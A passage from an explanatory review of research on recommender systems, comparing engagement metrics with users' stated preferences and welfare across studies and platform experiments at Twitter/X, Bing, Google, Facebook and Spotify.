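If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.06 SD would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's timeline scored higher than a random chronological tweet 52% of the time. For political tweets, an effect of −0.18 SD would mean that it scored higher 45% of the time. So people were nearly indifferent between the timelines overall, but liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones.

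The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards opposing political groups (0.24 SD), and users felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (0.17 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether changes bring users back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

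In Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline. A test based on stated preferences across all tweets would also have favoured that timeline, by a tiny margin. The two criteria give different results only for political tweets, and an overall average would hide that difference.

The study did not record which tweets each participant engaged with, so the political result has two possible explanations. The algorithm may have correctly predicted that people would engage with tweets they didn't want, or it may have predicted engagement badly. Only the first explanation would mean that people's engagement differed from their stated preferences.

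### The effects of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than Twitter's ranking, and was less partisan and less hostile.

But the new timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, which was part of what users said they wanted. It was less hostile because it removed attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It did not significantly change how people felt about either side.

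This side effect may be avoidable. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers, and the researchers had broken the ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, users saw much less hostile content, and their exposure to their own side did not increase. A platform could also choose from far more than 20 tweets, and might find civil posts from opponents that people would be happy to see.

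*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a small study, got a different result by asking 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design an ideal news feed for a fictional person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as a feed ranked by engagement, and put more trustworthy sources at the top.

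These participants were choosing for somebody else, from 15 posts that the researchers had selected for political variety. People may think others should see both sides but want to see less of the other side themselves. The study also can't show how common it is for people to engage with things they say they don't want, because Kim and colleagues recruited only people who had done so in a preliminary survey.

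### Stated values and replies on X

Asking people about every post is impractical on a large platform, but researchers can ask them once about their general values and compare the answers with their feeds. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, did this with 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024.

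The study worked as follows:

1. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition.
2. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from X's algorithmic "For You" feed.
3. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.
4. The researchers estimated how strongly the algorithm promoted or demoted each value when it selected from followed accounts.

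They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in the posts. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 between people's own values and the values the algorithm promoted. People followed accounts that shared their values to some extent, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts that matched those values less well.

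The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study also found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04). The evidence for a mismatch among Democrats is therefore stronger than the evidence that the algorithm works against its users' values in general.

To explain the mismatch, the researchers looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after their feeds were collected. The table shows how well the values in the posts participants engaged with matched the participants' own values.

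| Type of engagement | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to things that didn't. Only 6.8% of recorded engagement was replies. However, the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other kind of engagement counted as much as a like, replies would account for about two thirds of the weighted total:

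(6.8 × 27) / (6.8 × 27 + 93.2) ≈ 0.66.

This is a rough illustration, because the algorithm weights predictions for each post rather than past actions. But it shows how a rare behaviour can dominate a reward that combines several measures. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this leads to a feedback loop in which users reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm learns to show them more such posts, and they reply to those too.

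The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of participants' own engagement used 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. The study is also observational, so other explanations are possible, such as the algorithm promoting whatever is popular across X, regardless of how a particular user replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

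Some coverage claimed more than the data support. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the data show the opposite for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement.

The best support for the feedback loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier, who wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been causing people to see more content of that kind. Bier said this was no longer true. In July, X had increased the weight on predicted replies 15-fold for posts by friends, which Bier said cut "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger) by an order of magnitude.

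Bier did not explain how X had measured ragebait. Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back* describes a change that gave more visibility to posts between people who follow each other. Bier reported 3.15% more replies and 1.8% more original posts after the change. Those figures measure activity, so they can't show whether feeds now fit people's values better. The study describes X's feed in autumn 2024, and assessing the current version would require a new study.

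### When people's answers disagree

These studies use different standards of welfare, so a platform can do well by one and badly by another. Leqi and colleagues asked how much people enjoyed a comic, Milli and colleagues asked what they wanted to see more of, and Epstein and colleagues asked what they valued in life.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed this in a randomised experiment. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read various news articles, and trained models to predict both answers. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. Each person got either the article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. Recommendations based on ideal wants were more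 likely to be personal finance tips, for example, and less likely to be a story about a paternity scandal.

The table compares 2,504 people for whom the two predictions differed. Ratings are on a seven-point scale. Everyone had to read the article, whether or not they chose it, so the ratings aren't limited to people who wanted to read it.

| Outcome | Article for actual wants | Article for ideal wants |
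|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt it made them better off | 3.20 | 3.91 |

An A/B test on clicks or a survey about enjoyment would favour the first kind of article, while a survey about time well spent would favour the second. The experiment shows that the choice of recommendation caused these differences, but not which question measures welfare. The last two rows matter most if welfare means the judgement of the reflective "system 2" in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but if it means pleasure, the clicks were a good guide.

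Survey measures can also disagree over longer periods. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a study of 9,386 people, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. One of their five algorithms, which added posts from reliable news sources, reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by 0.044 SD but worsened users' reports of their experiences on the platforms by 0.068 SD. Across all five algorithms, the study found no effect on well-being. To judge from these results whether the added news made users better off, one has to decide how much each measure counts.

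### What self-reports add to behavioural data

Answers can be wrong as well as inconsistent. In the study of X, both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm promoted values slightly in line with their own, so they underestimated the mismatch. People may also say they want serious news because they think they should want it. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for a fictional person partly to reduce this pressure, though acting as a designer may also pressure people to give responsible answers.

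Even so, imperfect answers can provide information that behaviour can't. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can't use session lengths to distinguish a feed with a pull of 0.5 and a span of 0.875 from one with a pull of 0.875 and a span of 0.5. But on average the user wants about 89% of the items from the first feed and only 22% from the second, so the platform could tell the feeds apart by asking people whether they had wanted a randomly chosen item, if their answers were accurate.

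Now suppose that people answer correctly only 70% of the time, about as often as the comic readers remembered whether they had liked a comic. The figures become 66% and 39%. The gap is smaller, but the better feed still scores higher. Random mistakes therefore mean that surveys need more respondents to detect a difference, but they don't reverse the conclusions.

Mistakes that depend on the content are more serious. Suppose the first feed is light comedy and the second is political news that people feel they ought to follow. If people deny having wanted 40% of the comedy they did want, and claim to have wanted half of the news they didn't, they will say they wanted 53% of the comedy and 61% of the news. A platform relying on the survey would then pick the worse feed, however many people it asked.

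## Platform experiments in which the measured gain misled

Platforms usually judge a change by what people do in an A/B test, not by what they say in a survey. In the best-known example of such a test misleading a platform, a fault made the search results on Microsoft's Bing much worse, yet two of the company's main measures of success went up.

### Why bad search results looked good

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that a fault that made Bing show poor search results raised distinct queries per user by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked more relevant next to the poor results. Bing's long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the fault counted as an improvement when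 judged by short-term versions of those goals.

To work out what Bing should measure instead, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Experimenters can't use the number of users to judge an A/B test, because they set the size of each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling, and a fall may mean that they found the answer quickly or gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

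Suppose that 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month with two queries per session, which makes 20,000 queries. A fault that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22,000. If people then lose patience and come back only nine times a month, the total drops to 19,800. Sessions have to fall by more than 9% before the total drops below 20,000 and the harm becomes visible. If revenue per session rises by 30%, sessions have to fall by more than 23% before total revenue drops.

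Kohavi and colleagues inferred this later loss, without measuring it, by comparing the fault to a shop that raises its prices and gradually loses customers. Better evidence came from a later experiment in which Bing made its results worse on purpose. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) quotes the experiment's finding that users worked harder to complete the same tasks, gradually lost confidence and returned less often.

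Sessions per user still measures behaviour, and someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later also adds a session. Kohavi and colleagues found that running experiments longer did not give more precise estimates for several of Bing's key metrics.

### How Google measured what users had learned

Google had a similar problem with advertisements. Showing more ads on a results page earns more money at first, but if the ads are poor, people may learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, call this "ads blindness", and they call the opposite, when people become more willing to click on ads, "ads sightedness".

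A made-up example shows how ad blindness can reverse a result. Version A shows three ads per search, and people click on 2% of them, which gives 6 clicks per 100 searches. Version B shows four ads. The extra ads are less relevant, so the click rate drops to 1.6%, but version B still gets 6.4 clicks, a gain of 7%. If people who see version B for months become 10% less likely to click on any ad, the rate falls to 1.44% and version B gets 5.76 clicks, 4% fewer than version A.

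It might seem enough to run the test for months and watch the gap between the groups. In a blog post about the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain why this failed. The immediate effect of a change varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Those variations can easily be larger than the effect of learning, and the team found it basically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model. They changed the design of the experiment instead:

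1. In a pre-period, both groups see version A, to check that they behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, which usually lasts about three months, one group sees version B and the other stays on version A.
3. In a post-period, both groups see version A again.

During the post-period both groups see the same thing, so any difference in their behaviour must come from what they saw before. In the example, the group that had version A clicks on 2% of ads and the group that had version B on 1.8%.

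The drawback is that experimenters get the result only after the treatment period ends. To get it sooner, Google added another group, whose members see version B for only one day. Each day the system randomly picks new members for this group from a large pool of people who otherwise see version A. Experimenters can then compare, on any day, people who have seen version B for weeks with people who are seeing it for the first time in a long while. In the example, both groups click on 1.6% of ads at the start, and the long-term group's rate then drifts down to 1.44%.

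| Comparison | What the groups see today | What they saw before | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | B and A | B and A | Immediate effect and learning together |
| Post-period | A and A | B and A | Learning, after the test |
| One-day group | B and B | B and A | Learning, during the test |

The same design would work on the simulated users of Choc-Kale. In the five-item test described earlier, the Choc group had 18% more engagement than the Kale group. If the platform then showed both groups the same item in a post-period, the Choc group would engage with it 14% less, because its satisfaction had already fallen. The five-item test alone would not reveal that fall.

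### What causes ads blindness

Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant each ad was and how good the page behind it was.

This let the team predict long-term effects from quality measures available in a short test, and build those predictions into an overall evaluation criterion. They had few studies to learn from because each took months. The predictions worked for changes to which ads appear, but the effects of changing how the page looks were much harder to predict.

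In 2011 Google used the findings to change the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click on an ad. It later used them to cut the number of ads on mobile search by about 50% over two years. Google rolled out one step of that cut to another 10% of traffic each week for ten weeks. This gave it another way to study how users learn, because after the ten weeks everyone saw the same reduced number of ads but some people had been seeing it for longer.

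*Banner Ads Considered Harmful* (Gwern, 2017) quotes the Google paper's account of this launch, which says that people who got the change earlier had become more willing to click on ads. Google expected this to outweigh the revenue lost from showing fewer ads. Gwern points out that the paper doesn't separate the possible reasons for the gain, such as fewer people leaving, more searching and less ad blindness. Greater willingness to click on ads also benefits Google, and the main evidence that it reflects satisfaction is the finding that ad quality predicts it.

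The post-period only works if both groups see the same version, which may not happen on a personalised feed. Luo and colleagues found that the sleep-reminder campaign that raised late-night use on a short-video platform also raised total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and that use stayed higher for weeks after the reminders stopped. They attribute this to the recommender, which had learned from people's responses to the celebrity videos and kept showing them related content. Both groups were back on the same system, but it had learned from different responses in each group. A post-period on such a platform therefore measures changes in the users and the algorithm together.

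### Short tests that longer tests contradicted

Sigerson and colleagues collected published cases like these for a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. In some cases, the effect changed sign over time, and in others only its size changed.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is above the control group's after a year |
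| Facebook removes some quality rules from its ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is up after three months |
| Pinterest adds notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora, a music service, changes its number of audio ads | Some effect on listeners after two months | More than twice the effect after a year |

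In the second case, the rules against clickbait and "ad farms" had the biggest impact. The result resembles the example of the two headlines in the first section, except that Facebook's users eventually responded. With more clickbait, the platform seemed better off after a month but had less activity after two years.

The notification test shows how easily a company could miss such an effect. *Notifications: why less is more* (Analytics at Meta, 2023) says that the team ran the experiment for a year because it had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. Usage gradually recovered and passed the control group's. If the team had stopped at the usual time, it would have recorded a trade-off between satisfaction and usage that didn't exist in the long run.

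The workshop participants also estimated that, on social media, the effect of a new ranking on the number of daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect starts at zero and follows the kind of curve that Google found for ads, a seven-day test captures only 15% of it, a two-week test captures 28%, and a three-month test still misses an eighth.

These cases support the general idea behind Choc-Kale, that users can respond slowly and in the opposite direction to the immediate effect. They don't provide the numbers the model lacks, because each measures the result of a whole policy rather than the effect of a single item on a user's satisfaction.

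Long tests have their own problems. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns about unstable cookies, apparent trends that aren't real, and comparisons of only the people who stayed. Cookies are browser files that many sites use to recognise people. Someone who deletes one looks like a new user and may land in the other group, which makes the groups more alike. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026) adds that a change can look good at first and neutral later while still losing value, because some users have left.

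### Facebook without a ranking algorithm

It would be wrong to conclude from these cases that whatever raises engagement is bad for users. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off most of the News Feed's ranking for 0.05% of users. Big Technology's *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment. Then It Gave Up* describes the results from a leaked internal report:

- Engagement fell significantly, and the number of sessions was declining when the researcher wrote the report.
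- People hid 50% more posts.
- They saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them.
- "Meaningful social interactions", Facebook's measure of exchanges between friends, fell by 20%.
- Advertising revenue from the feed rose, because people scrolled further to find something interesting and passed more ads on the way.

Revenue rose for the same reason as at Bing, where a worse product made people work harder and see more ads. A test judged by revenue would have favoured the unranked feed. On this evidence, engagement was the better criterion, since it would have favoured the ranked feed.

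The 50% rise in hidden posts is the best sign that people disliked the unranked feed, since hiding a post is a deliberate rejection. But if people also scrolled past 50% more posts, they hid the same share as before. Even then, they had more unwanted posts to deal with.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 Facebook document, apparently about the same test, in which time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In experiments in 2020, a roughly chronological feed also reduced time spent, by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

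Facebook's normal ranking combines predictions of engagement with many rules that demote poor content, and these tests removed or weakened both. The rise in untrustworthy content may therefore come from losing the rules rather than the predictions. Many of the platform staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that quality and predicted engagement were negatively related, especially for political and health content, which supports this explanation. In the 2018 test, however, measures of harmful content rose sharply even though the researcher left one layer of quality rules in place.

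An unranked feed is also a weak baseline. Facebook connects people to groups, pages and acquaintances who post far more than anyone wants to read, so almost any sensible sorting should help. The tests don't compare ranking by engagement with ranking by what people say they want, as Milli and colleagues did in a simulation for Twitter. Gizmodo describes another leaked document in which a Facebook employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", but argued that the extra use came with a decline in the quality of people's experience.

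### Nine years without advertisements

Facebook has also kept a random group of users almost free of ads since 2013. People enter the group when they sign up and don't know they are in it. In 2022 it contained 0.5% of all users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used the group to measure how much people would have to be paid to give up Facebook, which clicks and viewing time can't show.

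The researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries. Each person got one offer of between $5 and $100, or the local equivalent, to stop using Facebook for a month. A random 2% of the choices were binding, and participants knew that theirs might be, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The researchers used the share of people who accepted each amount to estimate the median value of a month of Facebook.

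| | With ads | Without ads |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39,717 | 13,449 |
| Median value of one month | $31.04 | $31.95 |
| Time spent in the previous week | 9.4% lower | Baseline |

Users valued Facebook at an estimated 91 cents a month less with ads, with a 95% confidence interval from $3.06 less to $1.25 more. The study found no significant loss of welfare from ads, and its results make a loss of more than about 10% of Facebook's value to the median user unlikely. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in the published version, which has a final sample of 53,083.

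An A/B test on time spent would have shown a clear loss from ads, even though people valued the service about equally with and without them. This may be because an ad that takes someone to a shop ends the visit without making the person worse off. The annoyance of some ads may also cancel out the usefulness of others. In a search-engine experiment by Sahni and Zhang, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, users who saw 17% fewer ads were less satisfied than users who saw more.

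The overall average is more precise than the results for particular groups. In slides on the study, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a median value in the United States of $48.53 with ads and $52.90 without. The confidence interval for the difference runs from $12.82 lower with ads to $4.07 higher, so ads could still reduce the value for Americans by nearly a quarter.

The survey reached only people who still used Facebook, so it would miss anyone who had left because of the ads. The researchers consider this a minor problem because people in the two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time. A bigger limitation is that both groups used a service that depends on advertising, so the experiment measures the effect of the ads themselves but not of the business model. If the need to sell ads leads Facebook to favour content that keeps people scrolling, people without ads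 see that content too.

Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and had a financial interest in it. A fifth had worked there during the research. An independent experiment makes the result more credible. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid most ads for one group. For another, it replaced each person's ads with ads chosen for somebody else.

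Hiding 82% of the ads raised time on Facebook by only 6% over six weeks, and the effect on engagement was still small after 19 weeks. Badly matched ads had a larger effect. People who saw them clicked on fewer ads and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook. This fits Google's finding that ad quality strongly affects how people respond over time. Neither treatment changed how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks, but the researchers asked about this after six weeks, so the answers don't show whether people with badly matched ads valued Facebook less by the end of the 19 weeks.

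### How often short tests mislead

The experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that effects rarely change sign. Netflix researchers looked back at 200 A/B tests and found that in 95% of them, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions the experts named were changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some price tests.

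These exceptions are few but important because they involve content quality, where the mathematical models predict such errors. A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year with an error rate of 5% would make 500 wrong decisions. If short tests regularly favour lower quality, the effects of these errors add up rather than cancelling out, as many random errors would.

Agreement between a short test and a long one is also weak evidence about welfare when both measure the same thing. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the extra pull that lengthens sessions and makes users worse off has the same effect on the first day and a year later. A company's short and long tests would therefore agree perfectly even though its users were worse off throughout.

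The Bing test used random assignment, so it correctly showed that the fault caused the extra queries. But experimenters can't use randomisation to determine whether extra queries are good, how long to wait before judging the result, or what happens to people outside the test.

A randomised test can't ensure that a metric stays predictive once people start working to raise it. One workshop participant described how a company might find that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. The test would correctly report a rise in day-7 engagement, but day-7 engagement would probably no longer predict engagement on day 60.

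Gwern's experiment with ads on a personal website shows how much the choice of what to randomise can matter. Gwern switched the ads on and off in random two-day blocks for over nine months, measured total traffic, and estimated that showing ads to everyone would cut it by 14%. A test that split readers into two groups could have missed part of this loss, because readers put off by ads may not share the page, and the people who then never hear of it could have been in either group. The site is small and a time-zone mistake blurred the boundaries between blocks, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

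### Which results become public

Companies ran nearly all of these experiments themselves and choose which results to publish. The workshop participants thought that changes of sign are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. Suppose that companies run 1,000 long tests and the effect changes sign in 20 of them. If they publish half of those 20 and 1% of the other 980, about half of the published tests will show a change of sign, although the true rate is 2%.

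Other choices have the opposite effect. Teams usually stop a test early if a change has a very large effect, good or bad, so tests that run for months tend to be those with moderate effects. Companies also stop obviously bad changes sooner than good ones, which leaves less evidence about how harmful changes develop. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence that changes of sign are rare. The claim rests largely on the experience of people who work at the platforms.

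Companies also have a reason to publish cases in which a change eventually benefited both users and the company, as Google's cut in mobile ads and Facebook's cut in notifications did. They have less reason to publish a change that was good for users but permanently reduced revenue. The 2018 test of the unranked feed became public only because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents to regulators and Congress.

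## Return visits and surveys as substitutes for clicks

In the two-headline example, the bandit learned well and only its reward was wrong, which suggests keeping the algorithm and changing the reward. The two main replacements for clicks that platforms have tried are return visits and survey answers.

### Why a return might mean more than a click

People may keep scrolling without ever deciding to, but they have at least had time to think before opening an app again the next morning. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Bing made sessions per user a key metric for a similar reason.

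Optimising for long-term outcomes can change what a platform shows. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first but retention later rose. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a deployed method that sets the weights on signals such as clicks, shares and viewing time to maximise a long-term goal such as retention.

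But people also open apps on impulse. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate impulsive returns from considered ones by their timing. They assume that the urge left by a "moreish" session fades quickly, while a useful session makes people more likely to return for longer. In their model, each past session adds to the rate at which a user visits:

added visit rate = α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t),

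where t is the time since that session. On average, the session directly triggers α₁ impulsive visits and α₂ considered ones. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade, and β₁ is larger.

The table uses fading rates from the paper's experiments (β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1), with time in days and made-up values for α₁ and α₂.

| Per 100 sessions | Impulsive returns | Considered returns | All returns | Returns after the first day |
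|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moreish feed | 40 | 10 | 50 | 4 |
| Useful feed | 10 | 40 | 50 | 15 |

A platform that only counted returns would rate the two feeds equally, but one that also recorded when users returned could tell them apart. Session lengths could not separate pull from span in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because swapping the two left the data unchanged. With return times, swapping the two kinds of return changes the data as long as they fade at different speeds.

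Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data can estimate both effects from the timing of visits. It can then rank items by the considered returns they are likely to produce. The proof requires that users see varied content and that what they see doesn't depend on when they visited before. A recommender that learns from each visit would break the second condition.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by the considered part gave these users the highest possible utility. Ranking by both parts combined gave them about half as much, even when their impulses conflicted only slightly with their interests. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, equal to about 140 years of use for someone who opens an app 20 times a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users.

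The data can reveal a fast effect and a slow one, but Agarwal and colleagues assume that the slow one represents utility. They leave long-term addiction out of the model, and their method could not separate the two effects when they made both fade equally fast. They also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do that with content that keeps triggering impulsive visits.

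### Learning from a reward that arrives weeks late

A platform can record a click within seconds, but it has to wait two months to measure whether someone returned over that period. By then a large platform has made millions more recommendations. It can use a quicker proxy for return visits, but the proxy may favour the wrong items.

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, propose a way round this for new podcasts on Spotify. Their reward is the number of days on which a person listens to a show again in the 59 days after first trying it. This reward arrives one day at a time, and the early days help to predict the rest. The algorithm works as follows:

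1. Use data on older shows to learn how often listeners usually come back, how much shows differ, and how early listening relates to later listening.
2. Start each new show with the forecast for an average show and a wide margin of uncertainty.
3. Each day, update the forecast with what listeners have done so far, including those who tried the show only recently.
4. Choose shows by Thompson sampling, using each show's range of plausible forecasts.

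Suppose that listeners to older shows came back on 1 of the first 10 days and on 3.5 of all 59 days, on average. Shows that did better by one day early on did better by two days overall. If listeners to a new show come back on 1.5 of the first 10 days, then

forecast = 3.5 + 2 × w × (1.5 − 1),

where w, between 0 and 1, is how far the algorithm trusts the early average. With thousands of listeners, w is close to 1 and the forecast rises to 4.5. With only ten, the good start may be luck, so w might be 0.4 and the forecast 3.9.

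Listeners returned to the median Spotify show in the study on 3.4 days, and to a quarter of the shows on more than 4.6 days. With enough listeners, the first eight days of listening explained half of the variation between shows, and the first month explained 95%.

McDonald and colleagues then replayed real listening records in a simulation with 200 new shows and 180 days of recommendations. An algorithm that waited for the full reward had no feedback to guide its choices for the first 60 days. Another, which used only whether people listened on the day after discovering a show, performed about as well as the new method for about a month but then settled on a few shows that were not the best. The new method performed nearly as well as a hypothetical algorithm given all 59 days of data immediately.

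This success depends on new shows behaving like old ones. A follow-up, *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), tested the algorithm without what it had learned from older shows, and it did about as badly as waiting.

The follow-up also reports a two-month A/B test on a Spotify shelf of podcasts that the user hadn't heard before. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that the user would try them, multiplied by the number of days the user was then expected to listen. The existing version estimated expected listening days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave newer shows a standard value. The new version used the updated forecasts.

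| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shows tried for the first time | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening within 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening within 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

A test judged by how many shows people tried would have slightly favoured the old version. After further tests, Spotify used the method for all its users.

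The result supports the forecasts more than the bandit, because the tested version always ranked shows by their average forecast and didn't explore deliberately. The figures also count only listening that followed directly from the shelf, so they don't measure total listening or satisfaction. Counting days is biased towards daily programmes, which have about seven times as many new episodes to return for as weekly ones.

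Both versions use an approach meant to build what its designers call "listening habits". Zhang and colleagues quote the designers' hypothesis that such habits contribute to long-term satisfaction, but people can also keep a habit after it stops satisfying them.

### Returning out of habit

If people return out of habit, even when they would rather not, waiting longer to measure the reward won't correct it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much of people's use fits this description. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today increases demand tomorrow, and a lack of self-control, where people use something more than they would have chosen in advance.

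In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads. An app recorded participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers assigned two treatments at random and independently of each other.

The first tested for habits by paying one group of participants, for three weeks, $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

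The second tested for self-control problems. The app let one group set daily time limits that took effect the next day and that they usually couldn't override immediately. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they expected to stop when they wanted to.

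The researchers combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits cut because, in the long run, using less also weakens the habit.

The larger figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits decay. The participants were also volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits, so simply offering the feature would probably have had less effect. In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the researchers add that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment.

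They also point out that habits aren't always harmful, since someone may come back more often after learning how to get more from a service. Even people who overuse a service aren't necessarily worse off for having it. They estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of users' benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

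The experiment measured minutes rather than visits, but it raises a problem for Agarwal and colleagues' method. The effect of the payments shrank by just over a third between the two periods after they ended. At that rate, it would halve in four to five weeks. If unwanted habits fade as slowly as real interest, someone using the method could mistake one for the other.

We can't work out from an average of 31% how often return visits rank content wrongly, because that depends on how the share of unwanted returns varies between podcasts. If the share were 31% for every podcast, the podcasts with the most returns would still have the most wanted ones. But if the share varies, the ranking can be wrong. For example, a show with 30 return days, 40% of them unwanted, has 18 wanted days, while a show with 24 return days, 10% of them unwanted, has about 22.

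Allcott and colleagues found that self-control problems added less than ten minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. But they did not estimate the share of use due to these problems for individual videos or posts, which a recommender would need.

### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

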